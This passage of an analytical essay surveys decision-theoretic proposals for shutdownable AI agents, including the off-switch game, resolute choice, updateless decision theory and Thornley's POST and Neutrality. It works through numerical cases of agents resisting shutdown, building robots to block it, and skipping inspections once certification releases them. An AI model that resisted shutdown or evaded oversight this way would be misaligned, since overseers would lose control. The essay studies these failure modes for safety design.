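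The weak point is the condition that the agent's beliefs are accurate. Suppose bad actions pass the test 30 per cent of the time, but the agent believes the figure is 1.5 per cent. After a pass, it believes the action is good with probability 0.99, when the correct figure is 0.83, so it acts without asking. It carries out a bad action in 12 per cent of episodes, and its policy is worth 4.74, less than the 5.5 from always asking. The person would have caught 95 per cent of these mistakes. Even a refusal might not correct the agent, because it would interpret the refusal using the same mistaken belief.

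Neth argues that once people's answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its initial beliefs about their preferences. Those beliefs are presumably as hard to specify as a reward that captures what people want, and the off-switch game was attractive because a deferential agent seemed to make specifying such a reward unnecessary. Neth imagines an agent so confident in a plan to stop climate change that it goes ahead without asking, although the plan turns the sky permanently orange. The case for acting without asking is convincing if the agent's beliefs are sound. But people want an off-switch largely because they can't be sure of that, and the switch fails in episodes where the agent is confidently wrong.

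A designer might respond by keeping the agent less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that extra uncertainty made the agent more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. In the test example, an agent whose belief was capped at 0.94 would ask after every pass and lose 0.24 per episode by doing so. The cap also breaks the conditioning rule. At the start, the agent still judges overriding the person after a pass to be the better plan, so if it foresees the cap, it has a reason to remove it before running the test.

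### Ranking the instruction above the task

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) defend the uncertainty approach but conclude that it needs additions. In their version of the game, the agent learns the person's utility from a set of past choices. They prove that if the person makes errors, an agent with no uncertainty never defers. In their 1,000 simulations of learning from 30 error-prone choices, an agent that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. This result counts against standard learning systems that produce such estimates.

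On this account, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. If the agent is uncertain and the person makes errors, they prove only that the agent defers when deferring has the highest expected value. They respond to Neth's point about misleading answers by saying that they include such errors from the beginning, which concedes that deference has a threshold. On the point about intractable updating, they reply that approximate methods still do better than ignoring uncertainty, and they leave open how an agent should update over time.

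The incomplete preferences in Benavoli and colleagues' title are the person's. Someone who has to choose between a cheaper plan and a faster one may find neither better, and may choose differently on different days if forced to pick. These inconsistent choices look like errors to the agent, and the more errors it sees, the less reason it has to defer. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the person to be able to say that two options are incomparable.

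Their last proposal makes obedience independent of confidence, so an agent that is 99.99 per cent sure the person is mistaken still shuts down when told to. A bonus for following shutdown instructions would have to exceed the most the agent could gain from its tasks, which grows with the number of tasks. They therefore use a *lexicographic* ranking, which compares outcomes first by whether the agent followed the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Such a ranking is called non-Archimedean because no amount of task value can make up for disobedience.

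This removes the 0.95 threshold, but only once someone has given the shutdown instruction. The ranking treats obeying the instruction and carrying on without one as equally good. If a shutdown would leave the task unfinished, the tie-break favours episodes in which nobody gives the instruction, so the agent has a reason to prevent it from being given. Benavoli and colleagues don't model time, and they cite Thornley's observation that an agent may accept a loss now to manipulate the shutdown button later.

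## Reasons to keep a plan one would now reject

A designer could build an agent that carries out the best plan even if it later stops being best. This is resolute choice, which McClennen described as cooperation between an agent's present self and its later selves. Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight* that, in McClennen's 1990 account, adopting a plan changes how the agent later rates its options, so that it comes to favour what it planned. McClennen later considered other mechanisms, but admitted in 1997 that he had not found an account that fully satisfied him.

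Part of the case for resolute choice is that sophisticated agents can take sure losses. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose the agent dislikes unknown odds, and so treats a bet on black alone, or on yellow alone, as if it had a 20 per cent chance of winning. It has two routes to choose from:

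- On the first route, someone tosses a coin. After heads, the agent can bet on red, or on black with a bonus of 2. After tails, it can bet on red, or on yellow with a bonus of 2. A winning bet pays 100.
- The second route pays 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. It also pays a bonus of 1.

At the start, betting on black after heads and yellow after tails has a known one-third chance of winning, because the coin cancels out the unknown proportions. With the bonus, this plan is worth 35.3. Once the coin has landed heads, however, the agent values black at only 22 and red at 33.3, so it would switch to red. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch and takes the second route, worth 34.3, although the plan it gave up would have paid exactly 1 more whatever happened. A resolute agent takes the first route and bets as planned.

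To keep a plan it would now reject, the agent has to remember the plan and let options it no longer has affect its choice. Jaffray shows why by replacing the yellow bet after tails with another bet on black. The coin then no longer cancels the uncertainty about the colors, and the best plan is to bet on red after either result. After heads, the agent faces the same two bets in both versions, but a resolute agent chooses black in the original and red in the modified version.

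### Computing a plan that later selves will accept

The simplest resolute agent picks the best policy at the start and never revises it. Jaffray objects that this requires comparing every policy, and there may be far too many to compare. With two actions and two possible observations at each of five steps, a policy consists of 31 choices, so there are about 2.1 billion policies. Planners usually avoid this by working backwards from the last step and settling each choice separately. A resolute agent can't rely on that method alone, because its later choices depend on the rest of the plan.

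Jaffray therefore looks for weaker forms of cooperation. A plan is *dominated* if another plan would never do worse and would sometimes do better. In the least demanding arrangement, each later self agrees only to choose actions that belong to at least one undominated plan, and the agent works backwards through those options. Such an agent never pays to return to an earlier position or to avoid information, but it may combine actions from several undominated plans into a dominated one.

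To avoid a dominated plan, the agent can first generate a set of undominated plans by trying different probabilities for the events and finding a plan that maximises expected gain under each assignment. It then works backwards, choosing at each point the continuation it likes best among those that belong to a plan in the set. The result is always undominated, but the agent may later have to accept something it likes much less than the alternative.

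Jaffray doubts that later selves would accept arbitrarily large losses, so in the final version of the procedure each self accepts a continuation only if it falls short of the best available one by no more than a fixed amount. The procedure can then fail, because there may be no undominated plan that every self accepts. A designer who built an agent this way could guarantee that it would keep its plan only if the gain from switching stayed within that limit, and would need to know how large that gain could get.

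### When the reward is for having the plan

The urn agent needs resolve because of its unusual attitude to unknown odds. An agent that maximises expected utility, remembers everything and never changes its goals can also need resolve if something in the world responds to its plan.

In a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and the money will arrive in the morning, before it is time to drink. You don't have to drink to keep it. At midnight, being someone who will drink is well worth a day's illness. By the afternoon, you either have the money or you don't, and drinking would only make you ill. If you can foresee this at midnight, it is hard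 to see how you could form the intention. Kavka rules out outside arrangements that would give you a reason to drink, such as betting a friend that you will.

Derek Parfit described a similar case a year later. A driver whose car has broken down in the desert at night promises a stranger a large reward for a lift, to be paid at the driver's home. The driver can't deceive anyone. Once home, the driver would have no selfish reason to pay, and both know this, so the stranger drives on.

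In both cases, the plan with the best consequences includes an act that has only bad consequences by the time the agent has to perform it. The swap argument showed that no continuation beats the one in an optimal policy. It relies on the assumption that changing the policy's entry for a history m leaves the probability of reaching m unchanged. That assumption fails here because the scanner or the stranger responds to that entry.

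### Releasing an agent because of its predicted policy

Certification can create the same problem. Suppose overseers keep an agent in a test environment, which is worth 0 to it, and release it only if they predict that it will stop for an inspection halfway through its job. After release, finishing the job is worth 6 with the inspection and 10 without. If the overseers predict correctly with probability a, the two policies are worth

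Stop for the inspection: 6a

Skip the inspection: 10(1 − a)

With 90 per cent accuracy, stopping is worth 5.4 and skipping is worth 1, so an engineer can correctly prove that the best policy, judged from the start, always stops. (Below 62.5 per cent accuracy, this would be false.) But when the agent plans again after its release, stopping is worth 6 and skipping is worth 10, so it skips.

Unlike the archive agent's original policy, this policy contains no violation at any history. The agent has learned nothing unexpected, and its goals have not changed. However, the prediction that made stopping worthwhile has already been made, and the agent cannot change it.

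What happens next depends on the type of agent and on what the overseers examine. The table assumes that they make no mistakes.

| Agent | Overseers read its present plan | Overseers predict its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Released, skips, gets 10 | Not released, gets 0 |
| Resolute | Released, stops, gets 6 | Released, stops, gets 6 |
| Sophisticated | Not released, gets 0 | Not released, gets 0 |

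The naive agent is the dangerous one if the overseers look only at plans. It sincerely plans to stop for the inspection, so neither questioning it nor reading its intentions from its internal state would reveal a problem. The overseers have to work out what it will do when it re-plans knowing it has been released. A sophisticated agent knows that it would skip the inspection, so it can't sincerely plan to stop. It therefore stays in the test environment, even though it and the overseers would both be better off if it could commit itself to stopping.

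Only the resolute agent behaves as proved, and only while it remembers its plan. The overseers could instead penalize skipping by more than 4. This would work on all three agents, but the guarantee would then depend on the penalty. A later section covers such arrangements.

### Is it reasonable to follow through?

David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to keep a plan one would now reject. He held that an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The released agent gets 6 by stopping and would have got 0 without a plan to stop, so it should stop. By the same reasoning, the person in the toxin puzzle should drink the toxin, and Parfit's driver should pay.

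Michael Bratman replied that this makes the wrong comparison. Gustafsson (2022) puts the point this way in *Money-Pump Arguments*: the alternative to following the plan is no longer the situation the agent would have been in without it. The released agent can now choose only 6 or 10, not 0.

Even if Gauthier is right, his principle gives a weaker guarantee than full resoluteness. Suppose the agent discovers after release that, on this particular job, stopping would ruin its work and leave it with −2. It would then have been better off without the plan, so Gauthier's principle no longer requires it to stop. An engineer who relied on the principle would have to show that the agent never loses more by stopping than it gained from being released.

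Bratman does think that intentions should have some stability. An agent that reopened every question at every moment would waste effort and couldn't coordinate its actions over time. His test for whether an agent should keep a plan is whether it would later be glad it did or regret it. Someone who resists a third glass of wine will be glad the next morning, but someone who drinks the toxin will wish they hadn't. By this standard, the gym agent has a reason to exercise, because it will later be pleased that it did. The released agent would regret stopping, because it could have had 10. Bratman's account therefore supports sticking to a plan despite a passing temptation, but not in the case where the overseers rely on the agent to do so.

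Richard Holton focuses on whether to reconsider at all. People make resolutions because they expect to be tempted, and he argues that it can be reasonable not to reconsider a resolution even though doing so would change one's mind. But someone who does reconsider, and concludes that the balance of reasons has changed, shouldn't simply carry on. An agent that re-plans at every step reconsiders everything by design. To apply Holton's idea, a designer would have to exempt the inspection from re-planning and decide in advance which circumstances would allow the agent to reconsider it. The agent may stop for an inspection during an emergency if the list of exceptions is too short, but an overly long list may let it skip the inspection whenever its new plan favors doing so.

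### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson defends separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. This is part of a wider argument that rational agents must satisfy the axioms of expected utility, because agents who don't will pay for things they could have had for free. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and already has A. A trader offers to let it keep A for a small fee. If it refuses, the trader offers B in exchange for A, and if it refuses again, C. The trading ends once the agent accepts an offer. A sophisticated agent sees that it would accept C at the last step, so it would accept B at the second, and it would rather pay the fee than end up with B. A resolute agent refuses all three offers and keeps A for nothing, so it seems to escape the argument.

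Gustafsson replies that resoluteness stops looking plausible once someone specifies how it works, and distinguishes six versions.

| Version | How the agent keeps its plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It acts against its present preference | This is irrational if the preference covers everything the agent cares about |
| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | This suggests the original preferences were faulty |
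| Constraint | It becomes unable to deviate | Someone who has made a plan can still break it |
| Second-order | It has a further preference for being steadfast | That preference belongs with all its others |
| Fine-grained | It counts keeping the plan as part of the outcome | Having made a decision is not in itself a reason to stick to it |
| Conservative | It keeps the plan unless it prefers to deviate | Deviating isn't irrational if it has no preference for the plan |

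Some of these objections matter less for software than for people. A person who makes a plan may still be able to break it, but an engineer can prevent a program from doing so by storing the plan and switching off the planner. Gustafsson adds that the ability to bind oneself is an extra option that the original decision problem didn't include. That is a fair reply to someone who claims that the agent's preferences were fine, but an engineer is free to change the problem. However, a program with its planner switched off can't adapt to anything its plan left out.

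The fine-grained version is also easy to build. If the designer gives the released agent a bonus of more than 4 for keeping its plan, stopping becomes the better choice after release as well. The agent is then an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose utility depends on the complete history, and re-planning won't change its choice. A designer can build such an agent even if, as Gustafsson objects, it is irrational to care about a past decision for its own sake. A more practical worry is that the agent might adopt vague plans that it can keep without giving anything up.

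The conservative version wouldn't keep the released agent to its plan, because that agent strictly prefers to skip. It applies only when an agent has no preference either way, so it is relevant to the shutdown proposals in the next section.

Machina defended choices that depend on the past with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. When the coin favours Abigail, she wants Abigail to have the treat, although her options are the same as before the toss. Gustafsson answers that she cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. This preserves separability, but an agent needs a record of the toss whether its choices depend on the past or its outcomes include fairness.

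Gustafsson's argument is strongest against agents that need resolve because their preferences are cyclic or otherwise break the axioms. The remedy for those agents is to change their preferences. The released agent already satisfies the axioms, so that remedy doesn't apply. The remaining question is whether a past prediction can give the agent a reason to act now, and separability implies that it can't.

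### Rabinowicz's middle position

Rabinowicz accepts that resolute choice is a real alternative and a useful ability. But he regards it as a form of self-control, which people have in varying degrees. He denies that rationality requires it, because what is rational at a given moment depends on the agent's beliefs and values at that moment. He compares an agent over time to a couple who share their money but make decisions separately. A clever trader can profit by dealing with each in turn, even if neither does anything foolish. The couple would do better to coordinate, but failing to do so doesn't make either of them irrational.

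Rabinowicz's own proposal is *wise choice*, in which the agent considers only the plans it expects it would carry out if it adopted them, and picks the best one. In *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, Rabinowicz (2020) contrasts this with both standard policies. A sophisticated agent assumes that its earlier plans will have no influence on its later choices, whereas a wise agent allows that they might. Like the sophisticated agent, the wise agent still works backwards and predicts what it will do, while a resolute agent treats a problem with several steps as a single choice of plan.

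The outcome for the released agent then depends on whether adopting a plan to stop would actually cause it to stop. If it would, a wise agent adopts the plan, passes and gets 6. If not, it behaves like the sophisticated agent and gets 0. This helps with certification because the overseers can test how strongly the agent's earlier plans influence its later choices and how large a temptation it takes to override those plans.

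Rabinowicz also distinguishes following a plan from executing it automatically, remarking that "a resolute agent is not a robot". A resolute agent makes a new decision at every step and could deviate each time. A program that replays a stored list of actions executes its plan automatically and cannot deviate, while a program that re-plans and gives weight to its earlier plan keeps that plan only if the weight is large enough.

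### Choosing from the original standpoint

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, produces the same behaviour without storing a plan. Before each action, the agent works out which policy would have been best according to its *prior*, the probabilities it had before making any observations, and does what that policy prescribes for its current history. In the release example with 90 per cent accuracy, the policies are still worth 5.4 and 1 under the prior, so the agent stops for the inspection. The agent has to keep its prior and its original utility function, but it can use them to work out a lost plan again.

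An updateless agent still uses evidence, because its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. If nothing in the world responds to the policy itself, the swap argument applies, and the agent acts the same way as one that updates and re-plans, except possibly when options are tied. Their actions can differ when someone predicts what the agent would do in circumstances that may never arise, and acts on that prediction.

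In Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, the standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, or $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. An updateless agent pays even if it first hears of the game after the toss, whereas a resolute agent pays only if it had already adopted a plan to do so.

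An obvious objection is that the prior may have been badly wrong. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 30 per cent chance to a reckless client who pays 30, but only to agents that would skip inspections everywhere, including on jobs for other people. Otherwise the agent works for an ordinary client who reads no policies and values inspections, so the job is worth 10 with an inspection and 6 without. Judged from the prior, the policies are worth

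Always skip: 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.2

Stop for the ordinary client: 0.7 × 10 = 7

The agent then learns for certain that its client is the ordinary one. It also finds good evidence that reckless clients are much rarer than it assumed, perhaps 1 in 100. At that rate, stopping would be worth 9.9 and always skipping about 6.2. But the updateless agent still uses its prior of 30 per cent, so it skips the inspection and gets 6 instead of 10. It would do the same with any prior that gives the reckless client more than about 12 per cent.

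An agent that updates normally can recover from a poor prior by collecting evidence, but an updateless agent keeps giving weight to possibilities it has ruled out. A defender can say that the updateless agent is doing well by the only standard it had at the start, and that whoever supplied the prior is at fault, but this does little to help the ordinary client.

A compromise is to let the agent update normally up to some date and treat its beliefs on that date as the prior from then on. If the date is the start of the episode, the agent behaves much like a resolute one. For certification, the date has to come before the overseers examine the agent. If they examine it on Monday and it judges policies by its Tuesday beliefs, they have already made their prediction by then, and the agent will skip the inspection. But with the earlier date, the agent must keep relying on whatever mistaken beliefs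 it had at that time.

### How people handle their own plans

Hey and Lotito found that most subjects were naive or resolute, using problems like this one. The subject first chooses between a riskier route and a lottery that pays £31 with a 25 per cent chance and £1 otherwise. The riskier route has a 75 per cent chance of ending with nothing. If it doesn't, the subject chooses between £30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £50.

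At the start, the riskier route amounts to a choice between a 25 per cent chance of £30 and a 20 per cent chance of £50. Some people prefer the chance of £50 to all the other options, but would take the certain £30 if they got that far. Those who are naive choose the riskier route and then take the £30, which gives them a worse lottery than the £31 one they turned down. Those who are resolute choose the riskier route and gamble on the £50. Those who are sophisticated take the £31 lottery.

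The 50 student subjects faced 12 problems in three sets of four and bid for the right to play each one. The bids helped identify sophisticated subjects, who should bid less for a problem if they expect to abandon the best plan. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* fits a model of each type to every subject's choices and bids and reports which fits best. Among the 28 subjects whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility, and who could therefore be inconsistent, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

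*Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) used a simpler task and got a different result. Each of the 71 subjects divided €40 between left and right. Chance picked a side, the subject divided the money on that side again, and chance made the final pick. Each subject did this 27 times with different probabilities. The researchers added a *myopic* type, who treats each decision as the last. More than half of the subjects were resolute, and few were naive.

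In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues repeated the two-stage task without telling subjects the probabilities. They included expected-utility maximisers as a separate type and did not model naive subjects. The table shows how many subjects each type fitted best, counting only those in the paid version of this last experiment.

| Study | Naive | Myopic | Resolute | Sophisticated | Expected utility |
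|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 25 | – | 20 | 5 | – |
| Hey and Panaccione | 9 | 7 | 39 | 16 | – |
| Caferra and colleagues | – | 3 | 21 | 1 | 33 |

The individual labels are uncertain. For 35 of Hey and Panaccione's 71 subjects, no type fitted significantly better than the others at the 5 per cent level. Of the other 36, 61 per cent were resolute. The share of naive subjects also varies too much between the first two experiments to support a general figure.

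The number of resolute subjects surprised the researchers in both of these experiments. Hey and Lotito suggest that their subjects may have worked out a plan during the 15 minutes they had to study each set of problems. None of the three experiments rewarded subjects based on a prediction of what they would do. The results are therefore evidence about people's willingness to stick to a two-step plan for modest sums, but not about how they would behave in a case like Kavka's.

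## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

An indifferent agent needs a compensating reward that makes being shut down exactly as valuable as finishing the job. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes an agent that doesn't weigh the two against each other. This agent might prefer a three-day run in which it sorts more files to one of the same length in which it sorts fewer. But it would have no preference between a run that ends on Wednesday and one that ends on Friday, however many files it sorted in either.

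Thornley calls this condition *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a complete history, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it picks at random.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If you are indifferent between two ice creams, any improvement to one makes you prefer it. But you might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Your preferences are then *incomplete*. A POST agent's preferences are incomplete in the same way, because no improvement to a long run, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one. Thornley wants the lack of preference to survive such improvements because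 theorems by him and by Soares and colleagues imply that agents with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about their shutdown.

### From POST to leaving the button alone

Thornley addresses the concern that an agent that picks at random between short and long runs might resist shutdown half the time. He argues that, outside training, an agent never chooses between runs whose lengths are certain. An attempt to resist may fail, and engineers may call off a shutdown that the agent would have allowed, so resisting and allowing shutdown each carry some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late. He argues that a competent agent will assign these outcomes probabilities above zero, because an agent that updates by conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero, whatever it observes.

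The agent is therefore choosing between *lotteries*, or probability distributions over trajectories, with the same possible lengths. With three modest assumptions, POST extends to lotteries, so the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to the same set of lengths. Thornley then adds an assumption, which he illustrates with another ice cream example. A wheel determines which free flavour you get, and you have no preference between the flavours on it. For a dollar, the seller will bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice. You keep the dollar, because you would be paying to swap one outcome for another that you don't prefer.

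Applying this assumption to trajectory lengths gives a condition called *Neutrality*. Suppose two options have the same possible lengths. If one is at least as good as the other at every length, and better at one or more, the agent always chooses it, regardless of how the options affect the probability of each length.

Thornley's example is a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can either allow a shutdown or resist it with effort that could have made one more paperclip.

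| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each of the two possible shutdown times. Allowing it yields one more paperclip in both cases, so the neutral agent allows it.

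The last step covers choices with more than two options. Suppose the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one. Then it won't resist shutdown as long as each way of resisting is worse, in this column-by-column sense, than some way of allowing it. Thornley expects this condition to hold in almost all situations, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal.

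For the archive agent, leaving the button alone is worth 100 if it finishes its week and 0 if it is shut down. Disabling the button is worth 95 if that works and −5 if the shutdown happens anyway, so leaving it alone is 5 better in both cases. The memo raises the chance of a press from 2 per cent to 62 per cent, but a neutral agent doesn't use that chance in the comparison, so it makes the same choice when it re-plans on Wednesday as it did on Monday. Because neutrality applies to each choice the agent makes, the guarantee is step-level wherever resisting shutdown makes both outcomes worse.

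### Where neutrality is silent

An agent may block its shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Having several separate ways to shut the agent down would make this unlikely. The agent may also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley points out that exact copies would be neutral too, and that making capable copies that aren't neutral would take a conspicuous amount of work. But he accepts that POST alone doesn't rule out the agent building agents that resist.

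A subtler gap appears when the length of a run is evidence about something else. Suppose that resisting shutdown and surviving would show the agent that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step. Resisting is then worth 0 if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, while allowing shutdown is worth 1 if it comes early and 3 if it comes late. Neither option is better in both cases, so neutrality doesn't determine the choice. Thornley expects agents to be more uncertain about what people will let them do than about their own power, and surviving after allowing a shutdown is evidence that people will let the agent do more. He also expects such effects to shrink as the agent learns more about both, which would narrow this gap over the course of an episode.

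Neutrality is also silent about ordinary investments. Say an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 in the next step. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore extends the condition to one he calls *Neutrality+*, using two more assumptions: that preferences are transitive and that swapping one part of a lottery for an equally good one makes no difference. An agent that satisfies it ranks each option X by

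Σ E[u | X, length l]

which adds up the option's average utility at each possible length l without weighting the lengths by their probabilities. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. By choosing the utility scale for each length during training, a designer can make the agent act as if it gave the lengths any fixed probabilities. It behaves as you might if you were certain that nothing you did could affect when you would die.

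### The agent that forgot it could have had A

An agent with incomplete preferences can end up with a sure loss if it re-plans. Let A be a short run that makes 5 paperclips, A-minus a short run that makes 4, and B a long run. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either A or A-minus. It can keep A, or give it up and then choose between B and A-minus.

Since the agent has no preference between A and B, it may well pass up A. It also has no preference between B and A-minus, so once A is gone it may take A-minus. It then has one paperclip fewer than if it had taken A, and has gained nothing in return. If it tosses a fair coin at both choices, this happens a quarter of the time. The agent gets no new information and its preferences do not change. Neither choice goes against its preferences, so an agent that looks only at its present options would see no mistake.

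Losing a paperclip matters for safety only because of what the agent might do to avoid such losses. If it foresees them, it could complete its preferences by ranking every short run against every long one. It would then lose the property its designer trained and again have a reason to resist or seek shutdown.

Thornley's answer is resolute choice. An agent that plans at the start to end up with B, and does so, never takes A-minus and has no reason to complete its preferences. Gustafsson denies that this is rational, but Thornley argues that its rationality hardly matters to an engineer, who needs to know whether a designer can build an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it. He thinks this is undeniably possible. The reply resolves the philosophical objection, but it adds a second property that training must instil and the agent must keep.

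### A rule for breaking ties

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with preferential gaps choose plans that are certain to be worse than others they could have chosen. They considered agents that accept a trade only if they strictly prefer what they are offered. Such an agent keeps A in the example above and loses nothing. But if it can swap A for B and then B for A-plus, which is better than A, it refuses the first swap and so never gets A-plus. Thornley objected that this shows a fault in the trading rule, and that other rules are available.

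*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a choice rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each choice, the agent considers the plans still available and drops any that it ranks below another, along with any that it regards as exactly as good as a dropped one. It may pick any remaining plan that was not already worse than another of them at an earlier point. In the example, the agent starts with three plans: keep A, move on and take B, or move on and take A-minus. The last is worse than keeping A, so the agent picks one of the other two. If it moves on, both B and A-minus are acceptable by its present preferences, but it recalls that the plan to take A-minus was inferior from the start and takes B.

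The rule never makes the agent choose an option it currently ranks below an alternative, so it is a form of what Gustafsson calls conservative resolute choice. A tie-break is enough for a designer who only wants to prevent the loss.

Petersen proves that the rule makes even a naive agent dynamically consistent. A plan that is acceptable now stays acceptable as the agent carries it out, and the agent will never later accept a continuation it would have rejected at the start. This also holds under uncertainty, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Overseers who release an agent because of its predicted conduct break that condition. A sophisticated agent that uses the rule doesn't need the condition, but Petersen shows that under the usual rule for incomplete preferences, even a sophisticated agent can end up with an inferior outcome.

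The researcher Max Harms has pointed out that such an agent's later choices depend on its memory of earlier ones. Thornley replies that preferences alone never determine what an agent does over a series of choices. Every agent also needs a rule for such cases, and the resolute rule is one of the standard options. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the dependence on memory still matters in practice. As with Machina's agents, a restart from an incomplete saved state can undo the plan, because without a record of A, the agent may take A-minus.

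### Trammelling

Because of the tie-break, the agent takes B whenever it gets to the choice between B and A-minus. Someone who watched only that choice would conclude that the agent prefers B, and so prefers a long run to a short one. *Trammelling* is the worry that, over enough choices like this, the agent will come to act in every respect as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts that resolute agents act this way when they face money pumps.

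Petersen answers by distinguishing what an agent was permitted to choose from what it actually chose. A mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water might set off towards the water. From then on we can predict where it will end up, even though it didn't have to go there. We can predict this because the mule picked a plan at random, and a plan already specifies what to do in every event the agent thinks possible.

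This argument doesn't cover an agent that meets options it had never considered, because no earlier plan permitted or excluded them. For such an agent, Petersen proves that preferences don't become any more complete if no new outcomes appear as its choices unfold. If new outcomes do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how complete the preferences can become, so some gaps always remain. Petersen proves this for agents whose problems contain no chance events.

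Wentworth objected that what matters for shutdown is how the agent behaves after it has chosen a plan. As he understood the rule, an agent would pick a plan when it was switched on, perhaps one in which nobody presses the button, and would then actively prevent its operators from changing that. Knowing that the agent might have picked the other plan does little to reassure the operators.

Wentworth's description is accurate for an agent that is certain of its plans' outcomes. Such an agent has no preference between a long run in which it disables the button and a short run in which it doesn't, so it may choose the long one. A rule that keeps it to its plans would then make it disable the button. But Thornley's guarantee relies on neutrality as well as POST, and neutrality applies when the agent gives some probability to every length. Under Neutrality+, an agent can rank all the options that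 meet this condition, so there are no gaps among them for trammelling to close. The archive agent then leaves its button alone on Wednesday, whatever it planned on Monday, if it is free to follow its preferences on Wednesday.

### When sticking to the plan means resisting

That condition matters because a neutral agent can make a plan to resist shutdown that it would later prefer to drop. Thornley gives an example in which a coin toss decides how much money an agent can make. If the toss brings bad news, the agent works until step 4 and makes $2. If it brings good news, there is an 80 per cent chance that someone shuts the agent down at step 3, when it has made $2. Otherwise it works until step 4 and makes $5. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown for it after good news, which reduces the chance of shutdown at step 3 from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

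At step 3, both options are worth $2. Without the robot, only one in six of the runs that last to step 4 had good news, so the average at that step is $2.50. With the robot, four in nine did, and the average is $3.33. A neutral agent will therefore build the robot if it is free, even though the agent has no interest in longer runs for their own sake. The same "managing the news" affected the payment scheme of Soares and colleagues.

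Thornley considers the problem minor because the agent has to bind itself in advance. Without the robot, it would face the choice again after the good news. Resisting would then have a downside at both lengths and no benefit that the agent counts, so it would allow the shutdown. Robots also cost money, and the agent wouldn't build this one for $1. If it did build one, it would choose the cheapest method, which people would probably notice easily.

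However, a fully resolute agent doesn't need a robot, because it can bind itself by making a plan. Suppose that, after getting good news, the agent can pay 50 cents to resist shutdown in person.

| | Step 3 | Step 4 | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss: plan to allow | 2 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| Before the toss: plan to resist after good news | 1.50 | 3.11 | 4.61 |
| After good news: allow | 2 | 5 | 7 |
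| After good news: resist | 1.50 | 4.50 | 6 |

Before the toss, the agent's best plan is to resist shutdown if the news is good, but once good news arrives, it would rather allow the shutdown. A fully resolute agent resists anyway. A naive agent makes the same plan but drops it when the news arrives and allows the shutdown. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't resist in person, but it would still pay up to about 42 cents for the robot. In this example, re-planning removes a violation from the original plan, which is the opposite of what happened with the gym agent's inspection.

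Dynamic consistency fails here because neutrality ignores the probabilities of different run lengths, and good news changes what a long run is likely to contain. Petersen's theorem doesn't prevent this. It models an agent as having a set of utility functions. If the agent formed a preference only when all of them agreed, it would have no preference between allowing and resisting shutdown in the paperclip example, since some of the functions would favour long runs. Neutrality can produce a preference without that agreement.

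The designer therefore needs the weaker, conservative form of resoluteness, in which the agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This keeps the agent from taking A-minus but lets it abandon the plan to resist. Thornley's requirement that an agent be able to "make a plan and stick to it" doesn't distinguish this form from the stronger one, and an agent trained to stick to its plans in general might learn the stronger form and carry out the plan to resist even when it prefers not to.

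### Training agents to choose at random

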